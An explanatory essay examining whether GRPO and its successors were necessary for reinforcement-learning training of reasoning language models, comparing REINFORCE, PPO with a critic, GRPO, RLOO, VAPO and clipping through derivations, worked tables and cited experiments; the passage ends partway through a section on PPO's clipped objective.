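# Whether GRPO and Later Reinforcement Learning Refinements Were Needed for Reasoning Training

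## Reasoning training and the question about its algorithm

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before answering. Developers produce one by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which had comparable mathematical ability, and explained how it had trained the model. DeepSeek had used a fairly new algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and within weeks other groups were publishing modifications of it.

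The idea is simple enough that its timing needs explaining. Researchers had been prompting language models to write out their reasoning since 2022, and reinforcement learning is decades older. One possible explanation is that nobody had a suitable algorithm before GRPO. Judging that explanation requires knowing what GRPO does within a training run and what would have happened with an older algorithm.

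### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so researchers call the model being trained the policy. Training often starts from a base model, which has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict a huge body of text.

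*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes the training of R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained directly from its base model. At each step, the model wrote 16 complete answers, called rollouts, to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. The prompt told it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. Scores like these are called verifiable rewards, meaning that they come from a fixed check rather than from a human judge or a network trained to imitate one. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for using the tags properly, but nothing graded the reasoning itself.

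The last part of the step adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens in correct answers more probable and the tokens in wrong answers less probable. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its sampled answers that are correct. R1-Zero's average pass rate on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

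### The REINFORCE update

How should the weights change? Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for a complete answer, $r(y)$ for its reward and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that answer. Training should raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y)$$

The natural move is to follow the gradient of $J$, the direction in weight space along which it rises fastest. But the sum runs over every text the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it outright. The way round this, which Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on training language models with reinforcement learning, sets out step by step, is an identity from elementary calculus: $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting it gives

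$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

This is an average over answers the model samples, so a handful of rollouts is enough to estimate it. The reward is only a number that multiplies the rest of the expression, so the checker doesn't have to be differentiable and can be a crude comparison of two strings. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Each token therefore contributes its own gradient term, weighted by the reward for the whole answer.

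Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In its usual form it subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The advantage, $r(y) - b$, is how much better the answer did than expected.

A toy problem shows what the baseline is for. Suppose a model can give only two answers, A (right, reward 1) and B (wrong, reward 0), and has a single adjustable weight $\theta$, with the probability of A equal to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. Start at $p = 0.5$ and leave out the learning rate:

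| Sampled answer | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Update with no baseline | Update with baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, the model learns only from its successes. A baseline makes wrong answers push the weight in the useful direction too, because making B less likely makes A more likely. The average update is the same in both columns, but the updates in the last column have no noise.

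The effect is larger if the checker awards 11 points for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one. A right answer still earns one point more than a wrong one, and the average update is still +0.25. But without a baseline, the individual updates are now +5.5 and −5, at least twenty times the size of that average. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 makes every update +0.25 again.

A baseline $b$ never changes the average gradient, as long as it does not depend on which answer came up. It contributes $b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which is $b$ times the gradient of $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Probabilities always sum to 1, so that gradient is zero. The choice of baseline does affect how much noise is removed, and a bad choice can add noise. The usual choice is the expected reward, and much of the difference between algorithms is in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization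 (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, usually trains a second network to predict it, whereas GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

In the toy problem, the average update is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does. A model that never solves a problem therefore gets no signal from it, whatever the baseline. Even at a pass rate of 1%, a batch of 16 answers contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. So when reasoning training fails because the base model is weak, the algorithm can appear to be at fault.

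### How GRPO, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed one another

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. GRPO is a variant of PPO that saves memory by omitting the second network, and they used it to moderately improve a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not describe it.

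DeepSeek-R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, eleven months after GRPO. Researchers began modifying GRPO in earnest in March 2025, with the DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers. By May there were also VAPO, GPG and CPPO, all cited in *SEED-GRPO* (2025), which introduced another variant. Papers on these variants were still appearing in July 2026, when *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) examined how the best-known versions relate to each other.

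The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on mathematics and science benchmarks as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have brought. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one family of models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute the ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. GPT-4o would have needed roughly 9 times as much to match o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The uncertainty is wide (from 1 to 100 times for Anthropic's Claude models), and the figure includes the benefit of longer answers as well as the benefit of the training. For Claude, the two contributed about equally.

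### What "needed" could mean

Someone who calls GRPO or one of its successors necessary for reasoning training may mean that an older algorithm, run on the same model and problems, would not raise the scores at all. A weaker claim is that the older algorithm would reach the same scores but use more computing power, memory or researchers' time. Or they may mean that the older algorithm is unstable, so it does well for a while and then breaks down when the run gets long or the model gets large.

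These claims differ greatly in what they can explain. If nothing worked without the new algorithm, the field could have been held back until someone invented it. A difference in compute explains much less. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models most likely took under 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. Take the full 20%, and suppose an older algorithm had needed three times as much compute for the reinforcement learning. Total compute would have risen from roughly 120% of the ordinary model's to 160%, a third more, for a gain comparable to multiplying pretraining by ten. No well-funded laboratory would have declined that trade for years. If the older algorithm had needed a hundred times as much, the total would have been 2,100% and waiting would have been reasonable, so a difference in compute has to be about that large to account for a long delay.

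Much the same is true of stability. If a run's scores rise for several thousand steps before it collapses, the team has good reason to find out what went wrong. Only a collapse too early for any improvement to show would have hidden the opportunity, and in practice that is the same as the algorithm not working.

Even if reasoning training strictly required a new algorithm, that would not settle the question, because the algorithm would also need to have been hard to find. If it was a small change to a known method, the more interesting question is why nobody was looking for it.

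### The algorithm as missing piece, or as incidental

Developers' accounts give the algorithm a prominent place. OpenAI put its reinforcement learning algorithm at the centre of the o1 announcement. Shao and colleagues credited their model's mathematical ability to GRPO and better pretraining data. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists GRPO among DeepSeek's main innovations. There is also a plausible reason why PPO, the standard algorithm, would be poorly suited to reasoning training. Its second network has to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right. The DeepSeek-R1 report argues that this becomes less feasible as answers grow longer, as they do in reasoning training, because the model may later retract what it has written.

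People at the frontier were also unsure how to proceed. In a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, recalled that he had expected a reasoning method to take a long time because it seemed a big unanswered research question. He now thinks he was wrong. His colleague Ilya Sutskever had suspected it might not be so hard.

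Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI writes of an algorithm, or Epoch AI of a "major algorithmic innovation", the term can cover the whole procedure, including the problems, the checker, the long rollouts and the decision to spend heavily on all of them. Nobody disputes that this procedure was new to most of the field by 2024, but that doesn't show that its update rule had to be new.

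Nathan Lambert, whose lecture supplied the derivation above, takes the opposite view in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, written in 2025 as the first modifications were coming out. He wrote that "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm" and that many leading laboratories were not using it. Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model released on the same day as DeepSeek-R1, used a different policy-gradient method. Lambert thinks choices about batching and infrastructure often matter more than small differences between algorithms. If a new algorithm does not beat the old one by something like a factor of two, he thinks its gains probably come from tuning or another confounder.

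If the algorithm was incidental, something else has to explain the timing of reasoning training, and the usual candidate is the base model. Brown said in the same interview that reasoning training could have come earlier, but that it would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, also from Lambert's course, puts the threshold at models from about 2024, though it also lists more mature recipes and tooling as a reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that training makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but does not extend the range of problems it can solve, because the base model can already produce the successful lines of reasoning. If so, the algorithm only has to make that reasoning more likely. DeepSeek's conclusion similarly names hard questions, a reliable verifier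 and enough computing power as the key to unlocking what pretrained models can already do, and does not include GRPO.

An experiment can separate these views by replacing GRPO with an older algorithm while keeping the same capable base model, problems and checker. DeepSeek reported a small test of this kind on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its customary settings, but came close to matching it after a change to the setting that controls how much the updates rely on the second network's predictions. A team that tried PPO in 2022 with the default value might well have concluded that the whole approach didn't work, when it only needed to change a setting that was already adjustable.

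## How answers are scored, with and without a critic

In the toy problem, the expected reward was known to be 0.5. In a real run it is unknown, differs from prompt to prompt and rises as the model improves, so the algorithm has to estimate it. λ, the setting that made the difference in DeepSeek's small test, is part of how PPO makes this estimate.

### PPO's critic

PPO's second network is the critic, or value model. It is usually about as large as the policy, but it outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Before each token, it takes the prompt and the answer so far, $s_t$, and predicts the reward that the finished answer will get, $V(s_t)$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $V(s_t)$ estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy, on the same rollouts, to reduce the squared difference between its predictions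 and a target computed from the rewards.

The attraction of a critic is that it can give the tokens of one answer different advantages. Suppose its prediction stands at 0.25 until the model hits on the right substitution, jumps to 0.75, and stays there until the answer ends and proves correct. The jump suggests that one step did most of the work. PPO measures such jumps with the quantity

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

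where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with token $t$. In reasoning training this is zero for every token except the last, $T$, and the critic's prediction after the last token counts as zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, then adds up the present jump and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

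The full formula also has a discount factor for future rewards, but people who train language models commonly set it to 1, which removes its effect.

λ can be anything from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is just the change in the prediction that it caused. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel, because each one enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the actual final reward minus the critic's prediction, $R - V(s_t)$. If the substitution takes a single token, the example works out as follows:

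| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction or reward after it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token before the substitution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
| The substitution | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Any token after it, except the last | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |
| The last token | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The λ = 0 column looks better because it singles out the step that mattered. At λ = 1, every token before the substitution gets credit for what happened later, and only averaging over many rollouts removes this noise.

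But the λ = 0 column depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's prediction had stayed at 0.25 to the end despite the substitution, the last token would have received the entire +0.75 and the reasoning would have received nothing. A bad critic does much less damage at λ = 1. Its prediction $V(s_t)$ does not depend on which token comes next, so it acts as an ordinary baseline, and a poor baseline adds noise without changing the average update.

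### Why the usual λ fails on long answers

Most open-source versions of PPO set λ to 0.95 by default. The final reward appears only in the last term of the sum, so its weight in an earlier token's advantage is 0.95 raised to the number of tokens in between. The weight is about 0.006 for a token 100 steps from the end and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 steps from the end.

Reasoning models write answers of several thousand tokens, so at λ = 0.95 almost every token's advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. Whether the answer was correct barely affects it. The policy can still learn if the critic has learned to recognise good reasoning, but otherwise the policy learns the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1, the final reward has full weight however far away it is, which removes this problem.

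DeepSeek's comparison fits this account. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the company's report that appeared in *Nature*, reports results from training DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token (2.4 billion of 16 billion). PPO did far worse than GRPO at the customary setting of λ = 0.95. Raising λ to 1 closed most of the gap, though PPO remained slightly behind. These results cover one model on one benchmark. The team that ran the comparison had invented GRPO, so the comparison is probably not biased in PPO's favor.

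DeepSeek also dropped the critic because of the memory and computing time it would need. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion parameters, so a critic of similar size would have meant training two such networks instead of one. DeepSeek also considered the extra tuning that PPO needs. It concluded that GRPO was more practical for large models on limited resources, which is a much weaker claim than saying PPO does not work.

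### The baselines of GRPO and RLOO

GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar{r}$, from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets this advantage, so GRPO makes no attempt to find the step that mattered. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a method whose baseline predates GRPO by several years, compares each answer with the average of the others:

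$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. GRPO gives each correct answer 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven answers from each answer's reward. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so it gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so it gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

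The two pairs of numbers have the same proportions, and this is no accident. If $S$ is the sum of all the rewards, the other answers average $(S - r_i)/(G-1)$, and a little rearranging gives

$$r_i - \frac{S - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(r_i - \frac{S}{G}\right)$$

The bracket on the right is GRPO's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the two methods differ only by the constant factor $G/(G-1)$, which has the same effect as a small change to the learning rate. The factor is 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.07 for groups of sixteen.

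A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it does not depend on the answer being scored. GRPO's group mean includes that answer's own reward, so *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) lists GRPO as violating this condition and RLOO as meeting it. The violation makes the average update slightly shorter without changing its direction, because GRPO's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

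### Dividing by the standard deviation

That leaves the division as the only part of GRPO's scoring rule that RLOO lacks. Within one group it is harmless, since it multiplies all the advantages by the same number. Its effect is on how much different prompts count. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the advantages of the correct answers add up to $G\,p(1-p)$ without the division and to $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. For groups of sixteen:

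| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO advantages (correct, wrong) | Advantages without the division | Prompt's weight in GRPO | Prompt's weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87, −0.26 | +0.94, −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26, −3.87 | +0.06, −0.94 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The weights in the last two columns are relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time. Prompts of medium difficulty get the most weight with or without dividing by the standard deviation, but dividing roughly doubles the relative weight of prompts the model almost always or almost never solves. If all sixteen answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

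Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They note that other reinforcement learning methods commonly divide by a standard deviation too, but usually compute it over the whole batch, which rescales every prompt alike. Computing it separately for each prompt introduces what they call a difficulty bias, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division and a second normalization, by answer length.

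Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The main benefit of Dr. GRPO was shorter wrong answers at about the same accuracy, which they attribute to the length correction. Because they removed both normalizations at once, their experiment provides little evidence about whether the bias from dividing by the standard deviation does any harm.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They trained small networks on simulated control tasks with and without division by the group's standard deviation. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the two versions finished within 0.003 of each other in all but one task. The exception was swinging up a pendulum in 25 moves, where the version with the division scored lower. Rewards in that task are continuous, and some groups of attempts had almost identical results. The spread in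 one group could be hundreds of times the spread in another, so the division magnified meaningless differences. This cannot happen with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of up to sixteen, because the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers is always between 0.24 and 0.5. The division can therefore change one prompt's weight relative to another's by a factor of about two at most.

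### Other ways to weight answers

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of formulas for the advantage. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than twenty of them by two totals, which measure how strongly a formula pushes the model towards its correct answers to a prompt and how strongly it pushes the model away from its wrong ones. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO all keep the two totals equal. They differ only in how the totals vary with the pass rate and in the totals' overall size, which acts like a change in learning rate.

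The team then trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems, with learning rates adjusted so that no formula gained from its size alone. One was Qwen 2.5 7B, which first learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1's. The other was Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. These are some of the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems:

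| Formula | Pass rate, 7B model | Pass rate, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 37.5% |
| Reward alone, no baseline | 29.4% | not run |
| Reward minus group mean | 37.4% | 62.0% |
| The same, with more weight on hard prompts | 40.3% | 61.2% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 63.1% |

Decugis and colleagues call the third row GRPO, but they trained the version without the division. That version is the same as RLOO up to a constant. For the smaller model, the crudest formula produced more than half of the total gain. Subtracting the group mean added 8 points, and all the later changes together added about 3. Standard deviations for the last three rows are between 1 and 2.4 points, so the effects of the final steps are hard to tell apart from noise.

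The study found that unequal totals cause different problems depending on which is larger. A formula that mainly reinforces successes makes the model lose variety quickly, because correct answers resemble one another and the model settles on a narrow set of them. One that mainly penalizes failures preserves variety and gives fast early progress, but later the changes to the model's final layer line up along a single direction, and Decugis and colleagues report that the reward eventually declines. They also say this imbalance worsens performance in mathematics, which was not part of the reinforcement learning, but their results are mixed. The 7B model with doubled weight on failures scored lower than the balanced version on LiveCodeBench (35.7% against 37.4%) and higher on the 2024 AIME (43.1% against 37.9%).

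Difficulty involves a similar compromise. Hard prompts may teach the model more, but they produce few correct answers per group, which makes the updates noisier. For the 7B model, the best formulas put the most weight on prompts with pass rates between 30% and 50%. The 32B model gained nothing on LiveCodeBench from a focus on hard prompts, and its score on the 2024 AIME dropped from 58.4% to 41.2%. FADE, the method that gives the paper its name, starts with hard prompts and equal totals, then shifts towards medium prompts and towards punishing failures as training proceeds. On the 7B model, it reached its best score 20,000 steps before the best fixed formula did. Such savings matter to a laboratory's budget, but the training process already worked with the plain group mean.

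### VAPO and the repair of the critic

Yu Yue, Yufeng Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance kept the critic. They argued in *VAPO* (2025) that a good critic should beat group averages because it can locate the steps where an answer goes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-32B from its base version and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Plain PPO, with λ at 0.95, reached 5%. The critic failed to learn, the answers got shorter, and eventually the model gave answers with no reasoning. Published scores for the same base model were 47% with GRPO (from DeepSeek) and 50% with DAPO, a modified GRPO. VAPO, which is PPO with seven changes, reached 60%.

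The team removed the changes one at a time:

| Change to PPO | Score without it |
|---|---|
| Train the critic for a while before the policy starts to change | 11% |
| Train the critic with λ = 1 | 33% |
| Adapt the policy's λ to the length of the answer | 45% |
| Loosen the upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of its answer | 53% |
| Add a term that directly imitates correct answers | 54% |
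| Sample 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, instead of one to each of 8,192 | 55% |

The first three concern the critic and matter most. PPO's critic commonly starts as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, so the critic's predictions rise as an answer gets longer. Each token then appears to improve the answer, and this false credit accumulates. Training the critic first, on answers from a fixed policy, removes this error before it can harm the policy's training.

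The second change uses the full final reward to train the critic's predictions for early tokens. Plain PPO uses λ = 0.95 for the critic's training targets as well, so the critic learns mostly from its own later predictions.

The third sets the policy's λ to $1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ for an answer of $l$ tokens, with α at 0.05. λ is then 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Each advantage is calculated mostly from roughly the next 5% of the answer, instead of a fixed 20 tokens. The final reward still has almost no direct weight at the first token of a long answer (about $2 \times 10^{-9}$). VAPO therefore relies on its critic about as heavily as plain PPO does, and it succeeds because its critic is more reliable.

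It is less clear how much of VAPO's lead over DAPO comes from the critic. DAPO already has the looser clipping limit, equal token weights and repeated sampling, but it doesn't imitate correct answers directly. *VAPO* reports that its method scores 54% without the imitation term, only 4 points above DAPO's published score, on an exam with 30 problems. There was also a simpler way to fix PPO, which was to set λ to 1 throughout, so that the critic serves only as a baseline. *VAPO* acknowledges that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that did this, roughly matched GRPO and DAPO.

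### When a critic is worth having

Comparisons like these each use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues, of Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that which method wins depends on the batch size. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In these runs, PPO and GRPO used the same update rule but computed advantages differently.

The experiments used three kinds of task. In the control tasks, small networks learned to swing up a pendulum or make a simulated cheetah run, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. The batch size, or number of rollouts per update, ranged from 4 to 65,536 in these tasks. In the mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,000 problems and could write answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B worked on a computer through typed commands, in sessions of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests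 checked the result.

PPO used VAPO's length-dependent λ with three values of α. The easiest way to picture them is by the weight that the final reward keeps at the first token of a long answer: 0.00005 (heavy reliance on the critic), 0.14 (moderate) or 0.51 (light). The language-model scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
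|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up at large ones but overtook only the version of PPO that relied heavily on the critic. The control tasks mostly followed the same pattern, and at the largest batch sizes GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer. On the pendulum task, it overtook PPO with heavy reliance on the critic at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. On the cheetah task with 200 actions,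 PPO with moderate or light reliance on the critic was still ahead at the largest batch size.

Wei and colleagues explain this by separating two ways in which an update can point in the wrong direction. One is bias: even the average of infinitely many updates may point away from the true gradient, because the critic makes systematic errors. They measure it by the alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match. The other is noise, which they measure by a noise scale $\nu$, the variance of a single rollout's update relative to the squared length of the average one. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

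$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but does not change the alignment $c$. Suppose, as an invented example, that PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. With 16 rollouts, PPO's expected cosine is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.20, so PPO gives the better update despite its bias. With 4,096 rollouts, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two methods are equal at a batch of about 430 rollouts. Relying less on the critic raises PPO's alignment, which moves this crossing point to larger batches or removes it.

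GRPO's updates get noisier as the number of actions grows, because it uses one reward for all of them. Each added action brings more randomness to the update, but the reward carries no more information. On the cheetah task, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

The team checked the formula in the control tasks, where about two million rollouts gave them a nearly exact gradient for comparison, and it predicted the measured cosines well. In the cheetah runs, PPO had lower alignment at every checkpoint and lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. The team did not test the explanation this way for language models, whose updates also pass through an optimizer that changes their direction. The evidence for those models is the similar pattern of scores.

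In judging whether reasoning training needed GRPO, the size of the gap between GRPO and PPO matters more than which scored higher. The mathematics model scored 20.0 before training. With batches of four rollouts, the least favourable condition for GRPO, it reached 40.3 with GRPO and 43.0 with the best PPO. R1-Zero used batches of 512 rollouts. At the two nearest sizes in the mathematics runs, 256 and 1,024, GRPO and the best PPO were within a point of each other. In the terminal tasks, which did include batches of 512, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at that size. Nothing in these results suggests that a team with a sound version of PPO would have missed the improvement from training.

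The qualification "sound" is necessary because this PPO differed from the 2022 version. The critics began training before the policy did, used λ = 1 in their own training, and received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the grading tests. The hidden information made little difference in mathematics, where critics without it gave results within 0.9 points on held-out problems. The length-dependent λ does not seem essential either, since PPO with λ fixed at 1 scored within 0.004 of the light-reliance version at every batch size in the control tasks. The terminal results come from a single training run per condition, and nobody has repeated them with a critic that lacks the grading tests.

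The runs also show how a critic affects the compute needed for training. In the terminal tasks at a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. At small batches, PPO needed less compute. With 128 rollouts per update, it did about as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures exclude roughly 50 GPU-hours of preliminary training for the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with that training counted in full, GRPO used more than twice as much compute as PPO in the small-batch comparison. A laboratory willing to pay for reasoning training could have afforded either method.

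## Clipping and other limits on the size of an update

The advantage determines whether an update raises or lowers a token's probability. PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which limits how far that probability can move before the model writes new answers. DAPO, CISPO and GSPO, three of GRPO's best-known successors, change how this limit works.

### Why one batch serves several updates

Generating answers is usually the slowest part of reasoning training, and a few very long answers often cause much of the delay. Large batches keep the hardware busier. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice of sampling many answers at once, splitting them into smaller batches and making one update with each.

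DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and each update used 512 of them, so one batch was enough for 16 updates. By the last update, the answers came from a version of the model that was 15 updates old.

REINFORCE needs an average over the answers that the current model would write, so old answers give the wrong average. Take the toy problem again, with a right answer A, a wrong answer B and a baseline of 0.5. Suppose the model wrote a batch when it chose A half the time, and a few updates later it chooses A 80% of the time:

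| Answer | Share of the old batch | Share the current model would write | Ratio | Update | Update times ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Average over the batch | | | | +0.25 | +0.16 |

The correct average is $p(1-p) = 0.16$. The old batch contains too many wrong answers, so it gives 0.25 instead. The remedy is to multiply each update by the probability ratio, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it works for any quantity $f$:

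$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, f(y)$$

This ratio becomes unmanageable for long answers because it is the product of the ratios of all the tokens. If every token of a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO therefore weight each token by its own ratio, $\rho_t$. They also use clipping, which is meant to keep the current model close to the old one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, point out that this weighting is only an approximation, though a reasonable one while the two models remain close.

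### PPO's clipped objective

For each token, PPO tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any number outside the range with the nearer end. $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1. Raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that ratio, the objective stays at 1.2, so its gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1, lowering the probability increases the objective until the ratio falls to 0.8, below which the gradient is again zero.

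The minimum is there for tokens that have moved the wrong way. Updates for other answers may have cut a good token's ratio to 0.5, for example. Clipping alone would replace 0.5 with 0.8 and remove the gradient, so the token could not recover. The minimum picks the unclipped value, 0.5, and the push upwards continues. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through all the cases, which come to this:

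| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Push up | No push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Push up | Push down |
| Above 1.2 | No push | Push down |

Even with clipping, a single large update can overshoot the range. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can also move a clipped token's probability further.

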